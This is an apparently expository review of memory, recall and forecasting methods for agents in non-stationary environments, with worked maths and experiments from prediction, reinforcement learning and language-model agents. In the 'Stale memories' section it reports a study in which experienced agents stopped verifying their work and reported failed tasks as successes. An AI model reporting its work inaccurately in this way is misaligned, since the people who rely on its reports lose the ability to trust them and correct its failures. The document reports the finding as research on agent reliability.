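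If a run has N segments but only K different regimes, the agent has to learn K policies instead of N. With 100 segments and 4 regimes, it does a twenty-fifth of the learning. But this works only if the agent can recognise the regimes quickly. In the earlier coin-toss environment, a library of policies does not help even though there are only two regimes, because identifying which one has returned takes about as long as learning it from scratch.

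*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a case in which regimes were easy to recognise. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. In one game, a horizontal control reverses at level 5 and again at level 6. Anthropic's Opus 5 model wrote scripts to play this game in three runs, and all three scripts carried the old direction into level 5. In one run, the model then tracked the change by overwriting the stored direction, so the script was wrong again at level 6. In the other two, it made the direction a setting in the script, which gave it a library of two policies. At level 6 it tried both values and found the right one within a few actions.

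### Language-model agents that keep notes

Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters when they release it. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is drawing on a separate database of earlier conversations, according to Transformer. An agent built on a frozen model can similarly improve with experience by writing notes and reading them before later tasks.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, designed a memory of short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and advice. It works in a loop:

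1. The agent compares a new task with earlier ones using embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. It adds the lessons from the most similar tasks to its instructions.
2. After the agent finishes, a language model judges whether it succeeded.
3. The agent extracts new lessons from the attempt, including warnings if it failed, and adds them to the store.

On WebArena, a test of agents completing tasks on websites, this memory raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, from 40.5% to 48.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the rate rose from 34.2% to 38.8%. Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the agent's success rate on shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. The judge was right only 73% of the time on these tasks, but results were similar with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate.

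*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) compared more than ten kinds of memory on ten datasets turned into streams of tasks. One simple method, ExpRAG, stores past attempts and adds those most similar to the current task to the model's prompt. Another, ReMem, also lets the model remove and reorganise entries while it works. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses a design similar to ExpRAG's, with complete records of past attempts.

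With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReMem succeeded in 78% of tasks across four simulated environments and ExpRAG in 63%. An agent that reasoned step by step but kept no lessons from earlier tasks succeeded in 57%, so ExpRAG's simple memory added only 6 points. ReMem's gains correlated with the similarity of tasks within a dataset, at 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude.

A memory can also store bad examples. When Wei and colleagues kept failed attempts along with successful ones, ExpRAG's success rate on simulated household tasks fell from 59% to 25% with Gemini, and ReMem's fell from 66% to 57%. The contrast with ReasoningBank suggests that failures help when the agent extracts a lesson from them but hurt when it treats them as examples to follow.

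In these tests, the rules stayed the same from one task to the next. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that such methods have shown their gains on stationary, single-domain benchmarks. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) likewise finds that many agent evaluations include no change over time.

### Finding the wrong memory

A lookup returns the nearest entries even if none of them is close. The weights in Neural Episodic Control always add up to one, so the estimate does not show how far away the neighbours are. If the three original memories in the earlier example were ten times as far away, none of them would be a good match, but the estimate would change only from 8.4 to 8.5.

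REGENT avoids part of this problem by relying more on its network as the distance grows. Sridhar and colleagues prove that, for discrete actions, the gap between REGENT and the expert is at most

min{H, H²(1 − e^(−10D))}

where H is the number of steps in an episode and D is the largest distance from any state to its nearest stored neighbour. The largest possible gap is H. In an episode of 100 steps, the bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.001, which means that the demonstrations must cover the environment very densely. The agent can do much better than this worst case, and in the experiments it generally improved as the researchers added demonstrations.

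Retrieving poorly matched experience can be worse than retrieving none. When Humphreys and colleagues cut their store of Go positions to 1% of its full size, the network predicted less accurately than one without retrieval. Retrieving random positions instead of similar ones also weakened the agent's play, though much less if it searched through possible future moves before choosing one.

A very close match can also leave out the variable that has changed. *GLOVE* (2026) tests this in MountainCar, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The researchers weakened the engine after the agent had built up its memory. The car can still be at the same position and speed as before, so a search that compares only those two numbers finds a perfect match. Under REGENT's formula, a distance of 0 gives all the weight to the copied action, which was right for the stronger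 engine.

Learned keys solve only part of this problem. Pritzel and colleagues found that training their keys on reward helped in games where a few pixels determine an action's value, because a general measure of similarity between images can miss such details. But if the engine's strength never varied in training, training would not have taught the network to include it in the key.

Including recent outcomes in the search can help. Goyal and colleagues matched moments using summaries of the steps leading up to each one, so the summaries could reflect how the car responded to its last few commands. The agent must act briefly under the new conditions before the difference appears.

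Another remedy is to retrieve less often. In *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories*, Lu and colleagues trained a network to predict what would happen next in an environment where some situations recurred. The training penalized wrong predictions but not the answer "don't know". The network learned to retrieve memories mainly when it was uncertain, which reduced the risk of confident errors based on irrelevant memories.

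### Stale memories

Even the right entry is harmful if it is out of date. Episodic control keeps old values in its average. Suppose the agent in the earlier example returns to a situation at a distance of 0.1 from its new entry, with the three old entries as far away as before. Its estimate for going left is then 4.8, about halfway between the old estimate and the new outcome. The agent must fail more times in nearby situations before the old entries stop affecting its estimate.

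*Experience Rot* (2026) finds a more serious effect in language-model agents. The researchers let agents use small synthetic online services, then changed one detail of the interface without announcing it. Agents with successful experience of the old version had stopped checking their results and reported failures as successes. When the documentation was incomplete, the experienced agents did worse than agents with no experience.

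Neither labelling memories with version numbers nor pointing the agents to the documentation reliably fixed this. Checking the stored result worked but required extra calls to the model. The experiments used single, silent changes to isolate the effect of experience, but some real changes produce error messages, which could make them easier to notice.

The same problem occurs with real software. *SKILL.nb* (2026) tested agents on GitLab, a platform for managing code. The agents built memories on version 15, then used them, frozen, on versions 16 and 18. Agents without old memories did better on the newer versions than on version 15, so the newer versions were not harder. But with the standard memory systems, the frozen memories reduced performance. Many contained details that had changed, such as button identifiers and positions on the page. The paper's own system, which formalises only selected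 parts of a workflow, avoided the loss. Notes about the purpose of a step are likely to stay useful for longer than notes about where to click.

A change can make a memory false without directly contradicting it. If a user mentions moving to another city, a note about their regular gym is probably out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios about everyday topics to test whether models recognise that an old belief is outdated, reject questions that assume it, and apply the new facts without a reminder. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question and struggled to work out which related memories a change had made invalid.

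*SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable skills that language-model agents store, reports that current systems largely lack ways to detect changes in their environment before a skill fails. It adds that an attacker could exploit this by changing the conditions around a skill without altering the skill itself.

An agent may fail when a change occurs and recover later, so its average score can hide the failure. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) therefore separately scores the first task that a change affects. It also measures whether agents update the outdated parts of their memory and keep the parts that are still correct.

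### What to keep

An agent that deletes each entry once it becomes false has to relearn the old regime if that regime returns. *EvoArena* (2026), a benchmark of environments that change from version to version, notes that memory systems usually consolidate their contents towards the latest state. This can remove both the earlier state and the reason for the update. An agent that records when and under what conditions an entry held can stop using the entry but keep it in memory.

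Keeping everything also has drawbacks. ReasoningBank adds lessons to its store but never removes them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that as an unmanaged memory grows, searches return more irrelevant material, and old lessons can interfere with new tasks when conditions shift. Search time is less of a constraint. Humphreys and colleagues report that their approximate method can handle billions of entries.

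If the store has a size limit, the rule for removing entries determines which regimes stay in it. Neural Episodic Control, when its memory is full, overwrites the entry that has gone longest without appearing among the nearest neighbours. This removes rare regimes first, even though the agent has few other chances to learn about them. CLEAR keeps a uniform random sample of all its experience. If a regime lasted 10,000 frames in a run of 900 million, a buffer of 5 million would contain about 56 of those frames on average. A designer who wants to protect rare regimes has to reserve space for them.

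### The case for recall

Recall's clearest advantage is speed. REGENT adapted to new Atari games with as few as 10,000 stored steps and no further training, while an earlier multi-game agent needed a million steps of additional training per game. An agent that recalls stored experience needs only enough evidence to recognise the situation, while a tracker that starts again has to try bad actions before it finds good ones.

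Recall also makes better use of rare events. Pritzel and colleagues point out that when rewards are rare, a neural network is trained mostly on unrewarded examples, so it tends to predict large rewards badly. A store can keep a single successful attempt as a separate entry, which the agent can use when a similar situation arises.

The main advantage of recall is that it does not require a correct theory of the change. The recaller in the two-room example does equally well whether the reward moves on a schedule or at random, and would do as well if another agent moved it. A forecaster with the wrong rule can confidently prepare for conditions that never arrive. A recaller can be wrong too, but it can often test a remembered action by trying it once, as the Opus 5 scripts did with the two directions of the control. Such testing is less useful where one wrong action does lasting harm.

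An agent can retrieve the right behaviour before a change shows if a reliable cue comes first. The holiday host, for example, goes to the shop early. The date is a sufficient cue if the same thing has happened at that time of year before.

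## Learning when time is an input

A learner with a longer record than the holiday host's can use the date more generally, by learning how the right answer depends on time and then working out the answer for future times. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of such learners in *Prospective Learning*. In practice, the main change to an ordinary learning system is to give it the time along with each example.

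### Judging a learner on the whole future

Standard learning theory treats examples as independent draws from one fixed distribution. The learner picks a single rule that did well on past examples and keeps using it. De Silva and colleagues change three parts of this picture:

- The data form a stochastic process, which is a random sequence Z₁, Z₂, … in which each Zₜ pairs an input Xₜ with its correct output Yₜ. The distribution may differ at every step, and each pair may depend on earlier ones.
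- The learner produces a sequence of rules h = (h₁, h₂, …), one for each step. This is equivalent to a single rule h(t, x) that takes the time as an input.
- The loss covers the whole future, averaged over all steps after the present one.

If ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the future loss after t steps is the long-run value, as τ grows, of

(1/τ) × Σ ℓ(hₛ(Xₛ), Yₛ), summed over s from t + 1 to t + τ

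The prospective risk Rₜ(h) is the expected value of this loss, given the data so far. The prospective Bayes risk, R*ₜ, is the lowest risk any learner could achieve from the same data.

At step t, the learner sets its rules for every later step. It receives no more data, so it can't correct itself as a tracker does. De Silva and colleagues defend this strict test by noting that a learner doesn't need to represent how the data change if it minimises only its current loss. Under prospective risk, missing even a small pattern of change can lead to large losses.

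### A coin with a schedule

The simplest example is a coin whose probability of heads alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 at each step. A rule that always predicts the same side is wrong 20% of the time on half of the steps and 80% of the time on the other half, so its error is 50%. More data do not help, because the overall share of heads only gets closer to a half.

A learner that always predicts the last outcome does even worse. It is wrong whenever two neighbouring outcomes differ, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

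A learner that counts heads and tails separately for odd and even steps soon finds that heads is more likely on one kind of step and tails on the other. Its error falls to 20%, the minimum possible, because the remaining errors are due to chance. De Silva and colleagues simulated three versions of this learner. The first was given that the coin alternates and that the two probabilities add up to 1. The second estimated the two probabilities separately, and the third used a generalised likelihood ratio test to check whether the distribution was changing. All three approached the minimum error, but those that made fewer assumptions needed more data.

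### How predictability fades

The alternating coin is as predictable a thousand steps ahead as one step ahead. Most processes are not. In another example, a state is either 0 or 1, and at each step it keeps its value with probability θ = 0.1 and flips otherwise. Let qₖ be the probability that the state k steps from now equals the present one. It can match after one more step either by matching now and staying, or by differing now and flipping:

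qₖ₊₁ = 0.1qₖ + 0.9(1 − qₖ)

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives qₖ₊₁ − 0.5 = −0.8(qₖ − 0.5). Since q₀ = 1, it follows that

qₖ = 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.8)^k

The best forecast is therefore the opposite of the present state at odd distances and the same state at even distances. Its error is (1 − 0.8^k)/2, which rises quickly towards chance:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
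| Error of the best forecast | 10% | 18% | 34% | 45% | 49% |

Averaged over an infinite future, even the best forecast is no better than a coin toss. De Silva and colleagues therefore also use a discounted loss, which gives the error k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.9, the weight halves about every seven steps, and the lowest possible risk is

(1 − γ) × Σ γ^(k−1) × (1 − 0.8^k)/2 = 1/2 − 0.8(1 − γ)/(2(1 − 0.8γ)) = 0.5 − 0.08/0.56 ≈ 0.357

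A learner that saw each outcome before predicting the next would be wrong only 10% of the time, so for a process like this, continued observation is far more useful than a long forecast.

Knowing the time doesn't help here either, because the flips follow no schedule. De Silva and colleagues trained neural networks on two tasks that switched according to this chain, and networks with and without a time input had similar risk, whether or not that risk was discounted. The latest state would have been the helpful input.

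A variation resets the chain to the first task every 10 steps, so the time shows how long ago the state was last certain. If the two tasks have opposite labels, the lowest possible error falls from 50% to about 28%, the average of (1 − 0.8^k)/2 for k from 0 to 9. Only the network with a time input approached the lowest possible risk.

### The theorem and its two conditions

The standard way to choose a rule from data is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the rule with the lowest average loss on past examples. Prospective ERM does the same for rules that depend on time. In its simplest form, it picks from a set Hₜ the sequence h with the smallest value of

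(1/t) × Σ ℓ(hₛ(xₛ), yₛ), summed over s from 1 to t

The version in the theorem is more cautious and compares sequences by the worst of their running averages. De Silva and colleagues prove that it works for any finite family of stochastic processes that meets two conditions:

1. **Consistency.** The sets grow as data arrive, H₁ ⊆ H₂ ⊆ …, and the lowest risk in Hₜ approaches the Bayes risk: E[min Rₜ(h) − R*ₜ] → 0.
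2. **Uniform concentration.** For all sequences in Hₜ at once, the loss measured on past data approaches the loss on the future. The expected size of the largest gap has to shrink to zero.

Under these conditions, for any ε and δ above zero, enough data brings the learner's risk within ε of the Bayes risk with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first condition explains why learning without time can fail. If Hₜ contains only fixed rules, there may be none with a risk near the minimum. Suppose two tasks alternate, with the same inputs but opposite labels. A fixed rule is wrong in one task wherever it is right in the other, so its error averages 50%, while a rule that depends on time can be right every time if the labels contain no noise. If only one input in three changes its label, a fixed rule can do better than chance, but it is still wrong about that input half the time. A larger network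 or more data would not reduce these errors.

The second condition is stability. The data may change, but a sequence of rules that has fitted the changes so far must continue to fit them. An environment that keeps changing its schedule can violate this condition. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it does not assure a learner that the pattern it has found will hold tomorrow.

For a process that repeats every T steps, prospective ERM amounts to T separate learning problems, one for each position in the cycle. The number of examples it needs grows at most in proportion to T. The learner does not need to be given the period, as long as the period has an upper limit, because it can select from sequences of every length.

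The theoretical sample-size requirement is very conservative. Part of it is to have at least 16T/ε² examples to come within 2ε of the lowest risk. With T = 40 and ε = 0.1, that is 64,000 examples to come within 0.2.

De Silva (2026) acknowledges another gap between the theorem and practice in *Prospective Learning and Control*. The theorem covers a learner that finds the exact minimum, but it does not guarantee that ordinary training of a finite network will find it.

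### Tests on scheduled tasks

To test the theory, De Silva and colleagues made long sequences of labelled examples in which the task changed on a schedule. In the synthetic sequence, each input was a number between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. For 20 steps the correct label was the number's sign, and for the next 20 it was the opposite sign.

The other two sequences used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Four tasks alternated, each lasting 10 steps. Some classes appeared in more than one task but with different labels. For example, an image from the fourth class had the label 4 in the first task and 1 in the second.

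The networks did not receive the raw step number. They received 50 features, the sine and cosine of πt/i for i from 1 to 25. Each pair of features repeats every 2i steps, so the periods run from 2 to 50 steps. De Silva gives these results for the network with a time input:

| Data | Schedule | Chance error | Prospective risk of the time-aware network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2 tasks, 20 steps each | 50% | Zero by about step 400 |
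| MNIST | 4 tasks, 10 steps each | 74.2% | Below 10% by step 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 tasks, 10 steps each | 74.2% | Below 20% by step 15,000 |

All three schedules repeat every 40 steps, so the network learned the synthetic one in about 10 cycles, while CIFAR-10 took 375.

De Silva and colleagues compared the method that takes time as an input with three that do not. Follow-the-Leader trains on all past data. Online SGD updates its network at every step using the last eight examples. Bayesian gradient descent is a continual-learning method that does not need to be told when the task changes. All three had far higher prospective risk than the method that uses time, and Follow-the-Leader stayed at or near chance.

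Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured prospective risk. They took each network as it was at step t and applied it unchanged to the remaining steps, whereas a tracker in real use would keep updating. But updating did not remove the problem. On the synthetic data, the researchers also measured each method's error at the current step, and the trackers' errors jumped every time the task switched.

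The comparison also lacks a learner that recalls past classifiers. On the synthetic data, a learner that had stored both classifiers could make just one mistake per switch, as the recaller does in the two-room example, for an error of 5%. The results therefore show that using time is much better than ignoring it, but they don't show how much better anticipation is than recall.

In a harder set of tests, the schedule was only partly predictable. The process switched between two pairs of tasks every 10 steps, and chance determined which task in the active pair came next. A learner could tell from the time which pair was active, but not which task. The network with a time input again approached the lowest possible risk, though more slowly, and the other methods did not.

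De Silva and colleagues built these sequences themselves because the tasks in standard continual-learning benchmarks do not follow a predictable order. The researchers do not settle which real applications would benefit from prospective learning.

### Is time cheap?

De Silva sums up the central message of this work as "time is cheap", meaning that adding time to a learner's inputs is a trivial change that lets it anticipate. Some of the evidence supports this. The change takes little programming, and it did no visible harm in the tests on the stationary chain, where time was useless.

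In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) found that the method also works on irregular data. They randomly varied the number of examples at each step around an average of one, so some steps had several and others had none. The time-aware network still reached a low risk. Decision trees can also take time as an input, and boosted trees learned faster than the network in the paper's tests.

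Training required more examples when the learner could not store them. On a periodic task, a network that could train repeatedly on all its past examples needed about 250, while one that trained on each example only once needed nearly 10 times as many.

The larger difficulty is how to represent time. Bai and colleagues compared two sets of features, the sines and cosines described above and powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on), on a periodic process and a drifting one. In the periodic process, two tasks with opposite labels alternated every 10 steps. In the drifting process, the inputs and the boundary between the two classes moved steadily in one direction, so every step brought a slightly new task.

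| Time features | Periodic switching | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| Sines and cosines | Succeeded | Failed |
| Powers of time | Failed | Succeeded |

The failures come from the shape of the features. Sines and cosines stay between −1 and 1 however long the process runs, so they give the network no simple way to extend a trend. Powers of time grow without limit and never repeat, so they are poorly suited to representing a cycle. A designer therefore has to know or guess what form the change takes before the network can learn its details.

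The choice of frequencies matters even when change is periodic. In the main tests, the feature pair with i = 20 repeats every 40 steps, which is the length of the cycle. The network had to learn which of the 25 supplied frequencies mattered and which task belonged to each part of the cycle, but it did not have to discover a frequency missing from its inputs. The 20-step cycle used by Bai and colleagues also matches one of the supplied periods, and they state that the features suit a periodic process, assuming the features include its true frequency.

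A mismatch between the true cycle and the supplied periods would matter because the learner has to forecast so far ahead. If the true cycle lasted 41 steps, a learner that relied on the 40-step features would gain one step per cycle and be completely out of phase after about 820 steps. The tests on images ran for up to 50,000 steps. A network could reduce the error by combining several features, but the combination would have to be very accurate to hold for that long. Some common cycles are also longer than the longest supplied period of 50 steps, such as a yearly pattern in daily data, which repeats every 365 steps.

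De Silva and colleagues also tried the frequencies that the original Transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses to mark word positions. These did poorly on MNIST. Many of the resulting features change so slowly that they are nearly constant over the relevant period. Where time enters the network also matters. On CIFAR-10, adding the time features to the raw image instead of to a later layer raised the risk by almost 0.2.

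De Silva accepts that a time representation is "not a free lunch" and compares choosing one to choosing a network's architecture. A time input is easy to add, but knowing which representation to use may be hard. Whether one representation would work for every kind of change is an open question, though De Silva thinks the evidence so far suggests not, at least for fixed sets of features.

### From predicting to acting

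An agent that predicts a change may also need to act before the change comes. Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, using a simple foraging task. An agent lives on a track of seven cells and can move one cell left or right or stay where it is. Two of the cells are food patches, with three empty cells between them. Each patch is active for 10 steps while the other is empty. The reward is highest when a patch becomes active and then decays exponentially. The agent sees only the reward in its own cell and is never returned to a starting position.

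The best strategy is to leave a patch while it still has some food and reach the other just as it becomes active. To see how much this matters, suppose that the reward starts at 1 and loses a fifth of its value at each step. Three strategies would then earn the following amounts per 20-step cycle:

| Strategy | Reward per cycle |
|---|---|
| Stay at one patch | 4.5 |
| Leave when the reward has disappeared | 3.0 |
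| Leave early and arrive as the other patch becomes active | 7.9 |

The agent that waits for the change does worse than one that never moves. It notices the change one step late and spends three steps travelling, so it misses the four largest rewards at every patch. The anticipating agent gives up only the last three rewards at each patch, which total about 0.5.

Bai and colleagues' algorithm trains two models, each of which takes a cell and a time as inputs. One predicts the immediate reward there, including in cells that the agent did not visit at that time. The other predicts the total discounted reward from that point on. At each step, the agent then makes a plan:

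1. It lists every possible sequence of six moves. With three choices per move, there are 3⁶ = 729.
2. For each sequence, it adds up the predicted immediate rewards along the way, discounting later ones.
3. It adds the second model's prediction for the final cell and time, to account for everything after the sixth step.
4. It makes the first move of the best sequence, observes the reward, updates its models and plans again.

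Looking six steps ahead is enough to show why leaving early yields more reward. In the example above, an agent that has just collected its seventh reward can leave, collect nothing for three steps and then collect 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. If it stays, it collects about 0.5 over the same six steps. A planner that looked only three steps ahead would count the steps without reward but miss the rewards that follow, unless its second model supplied them.

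This may be why the immediate-reward model contributed most to the agent's learning. When the researchers removed it, the agent learned poorly. Their two accounts differ on whether the other model speeds up learning. Bai and colleagues report that it does, while De Silva reports similar speeds with and without it.

The researchers compared the planner with three standard reinforcement learning methods: fitted Q-iteration, soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation. They tested each method with and without time as an input. Without it, none of them reached the best strategy, however long they trained. In one run of fitted Q-iteration, the agent stayed at the same patch for all 100 steps shown. With time as an input, all three eventually matched the best strategy, but they needed between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, compared with about 100 for the planner.

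The standard methods failed without time as an input and succeeded with it, as in the prediction tasks. But the time-agnostic agents were at a severe disadvantage because they chose their moves from their position alone. Knowing the size of the reward would also have let them work out how far the cycle had advanced, since the reward falls by the same steps every time.

An earlier foraging experiment in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* gives some idea of how much such clues help. The agents received their position and their last 20 actions as input. An agent that learned to minimise prospective risk without a time input left each patch a few steps too early, but still did much better than a standard agent. With time as an added input, it came close to the best strategy.

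The planner was also fast for reasons other than its use of time. The researchers gave it the exact effect of every move, while the reinforcement learning methods had to learn what their actions were worth by trial and error. The researchers' version of proximal policy optimisation also updated its policy only once every 512 steps, so it could not have matched a planner that needed 100. De Silva notes that in a more complex environment, the planner would need a learned world model, whose errors would build up over the six steps.

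The agent's behaviour also affected how fast it learned. After 200 steps of random movement, an agent that started following its own plans needed about 20 more steps to reach the best strategy, while one that kept moving at random needed about four times as much data. Decision trees again learned several times faster than neural networks.

Bai and colleagues prove a theorem for control that resembles the one for prediction. It also requires good estimates of the rewards the agent did not observe, and it does not specify how much data the agent needs.

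They describe their experiments as limited to a simple environment with deterministic movement and periodic rewards, and leave continuous spaces and complex real environments to future work. The rewards also follow their schedule whatever the agent does, so the task does not test change that the agent causes. Because the schedule depends only on time, the agent never has to infer an unobserved cause of the change.

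## Forecasting hidden variables and future performance

Many changes have a cause that the agent cannot observe and that the time alone predicts only roughly. For example, a delivery robot's load, a patient's sensitivity to insulin and a customer's tastes all affect how well an action works. To anticipate such changes, an agent can either infer the hidden variable and learn how it changes, or ignore the cause and forecast how well each policy will perform.

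### A hidden variable that moves between episodes

Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, describe the first approach with a dynamic-parameter Markov decision process. The agent's experience comes in episodes, and episode i has a hidden vector zᵢ, called a latent variable. This vector determines the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a; zᵢ) and the rewards r(s, a; zᵢ). It stays the same within an episode, so each episode is an ordinary stationary MDP. Between episodes, it moves according to a fixed rule:

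p(zᵢ₊₁ | zᵢ)

An earlier model, the hidden-parameter MDP, draws each episode's z independently, so one value doesn't help predict the next. If the agent knew z, it could add z to the state and use any standard learning method. Because it doesn't, it has to infer z from past episodes and predict the next value.

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, LILAC, has four parts:

- **An inference network** reads the full record τᵢ of an episode and outputs a normal distribution over its hidden variable, q(zᵢ | τᵢ).
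- **A decoder** predicts the next state and reward from the present state, the action and z.
- **A recurrent prior** predicts the next episode's z from the last one. It is an LSTM, a network that carries a memory forward from episode to episode.
- **A policy and a critic** both take the state and z as inputs. The policy chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward they will bring.

Before each episode, the prior predicts z, and the policy uses this prediction until the episode ends. LILAC then adds the episode to a replay buffer and trains all its networks on a sample of stored episodes, using the z that the inference network assigns to each one. Old rewards are still correct for the old value of z, so they don't distort training as they do in ordinary replay.

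The training objective is the sum of two parts, L_rep + L_RL:

L_rep = E[Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ; zᵢ) − Σᵢ KL(q(zᵢ | τᵢ) ‖ p(zᵢ | zᵢ₋₁))]

L_RL = E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ; z) − log π(aₜ | sₜ, z)]

The first term of L_rep is high when z explains what happened in the episode. The KL term measures how far the inferred distribution is from the predicted one. Reducing it improves the predictions and favours descriptions of the environment that change predictably. L_RL is the expected reward in the coming episode, plus a bonus for varied actions.

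### What LILAC gained

Xie and colleagues tested LILAC on simulated tasks in which the hidden conditions followed sine waves or circles:

| Task | What changes | Length of cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Position of an unseen target | 12.6 episodes |
| Half-Cheetah, a running robot | Target speed, from 0 to 3 | 12.6 episodes |
| Half-Cheetah with wind | Target speed, and wind force from 0 to 20 | 12.6 and 31.4 episodes |
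| Minitaur, a walking robot | The robot's mass, from 0.25 to 1.75 | 20.9 episodes |
| Open world | Wind direction, and the effect of each action | 31.4 and 50.3 periods of 100 steps |

The researchers compared LILAC with three methods. Soft actor-critic (SAC), on which LILAC is built, mixes all past episodes in one buffer. SLAC infers hidden variables within an episode but does not model how they change between episodes. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from recent experience, and the researchers ran it for 10 million steps. Over three runs per method, LILAC earned higher and steadier rewards in every task. SAC and PPO converged on behaviour that averaged over the different conditions, and SLAC's rewards rose and fell with the cycle.

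In the robot-arm task, the target moves 0.5 radians per episode around a circle with a radius of 0.1. An arm that always goes to the centre misses by 0.1, while one that goes to the target's previous position misses by 2 × 0.1 × sin(0.25) ≈ 0.05. A correct forecast of the target's next position removes the error. At speeds above about 1.05 radians per episode, going to the previous position is worse than going to the centre.

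LILAC performed about equally well when the target moved at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 radians per episode. With a fixed target, it matched SAC. Its rewards were lower when the target moved, probably because its forecasts were imprecise. LILAC also keeps its forecast for the whole episode, even if the first few steps contradict it. Xie and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as evidence arrives.

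Because these conditions are cyclical, recalling past targets could also have worked. After 25 episodes, the target is almost back where it was, so an arm that went to the target from 25 episodes earlier would miss by less than 0.01. The researchers did not include such a method.

### Irregular change

The latest value of z is not always enough to predict the next one. In the Half-Cheetah task, a target speed of 1.5 can be followed by 2.2 or 0.8, depending on whether the speed is rising or falling. LILAC's recurrent memory can track this direction, but the formal model p(zᵢ₊₁ | zᵢ) omits it unless z includes it.

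Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, argue that models of this form suit smooth change but accumulate errors when change is rapid. Their method, WISDOM, infers a value of z at every step, which allows for conditions that change during an episode. It then applies a wavelet transform to the sequence of these values, repeatedly averaging neighbouring values to capture the slow trend and taking their differences to capture rapid changes. WISDOM filters out some of the rapid changes as noise and trains a network to predict how the sequence continues.

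WISDOM averaged a 97% success rate on eight robot-arm tasks in which the target moved at random intervals of about 60 steps. COREP, which models the changes with a causal graph, averaged 84%, and SAC, which has no model of change, averaged 66%. TRIO, which models the changes with a Gaussian process, averaged only 12%, so a poor model of change can be much worse than none.

Other work drops the assumption that conditions stay fixed within an episode. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies a hidden parameter that drifts continuously and may return to earlier values. Run and Ding point out that an agent's belief about its hidden conditions can become outdated and later become useful again.

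### Forecasting performance directly

Prognosticator, the algorithm that Chandak and colleagues introduced in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, forecasts a policy's future performance without modeling the environment. It estimates how well a candidate policy would have done in each past episode, fits a curve to these estimates and extends the curve into the future. It then adjusts the policy to improve the predicted performance.

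The estimates have to come from episodes in which the agent followed other policies. Prognosticator corrects for this with importance weighting, which uses the same ratio of probabilities as CLEAR. If βᵢ was the policy in episode i, the estimate for a new policy π is

Ĵᵢ(π) = Σₜ γᵗrₜ × [π(a₀ | s₀)/βᵢ(a₀ | s₀)] × … × [π(aₜ | sₜ)/βᵢ(aₜ | sₜ)]

Suppose an episode consists of one choice between button A, which gives a reward of 10, and button B, which gives 5. The old policy pressed each half the time, and the new one would press A 80% of the time. The estimate is 10 × 0.8/0.5 = 16 if the old policy pressed A and 5 × 0.2/0.5 = 2 if it pressed B. These average to 9, which is the average reward the new policy would have received.

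A single estimate can be far from this average, especially in long episodes, because the ratios from each step are multiplied together. Ten steps with a ratio of 1.6 each give a weight of about 110. Chandak and colleagues therefore also tested a version that fits the curve by weighted least squares, so that episodes unlikely under the new policy count for less. This adds some bias but reduces noise.

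To improve the policy, Prognosticator needs the gradient of the forecast, which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ. By the chain rule, this is

dĴₖ₊₁/dθ = Σᵢ wᵢ × dĴᵢ/dθ

where k is the number of past episodes and wᵢ is how much the forecast changes when the estimate for episode i rises by one. In an ordinary least-squares fit, these weights depend only on the episode numbers.

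### Why the oldest episode counts negatively

The weights are easy to calculate for a straight line through four episodes. The average episode number is 2.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 5. The forecast for episode 5 therefore gives episode i the weight

wᵢ = 1/4 + (5 − 2.5)(i − 2.5)/5

which is −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for the four episodes. The forecast is thus a reweighting of stored experience in which the oldest episode counts negatively. Here are the forecasts for two invented policies:

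| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Forecast for episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Policy A | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Policy B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Policy B did worse than policy A in every past episode but has the higher forecast. A learner that averages past results with positive weights would choose A, however heavily it weights recent results. Prognosticator can find policies like B because it gives the first episode a negative weight, which favours policies that would have done badly in that episode and well in the latest ones.

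The weights add up to 1, so in a stationary environment the forecast is correct on average. But its variance is six times that of a plain average of four episodes, because the squares of the weights add up to 1.5, compared with 0.25 for the plain average.

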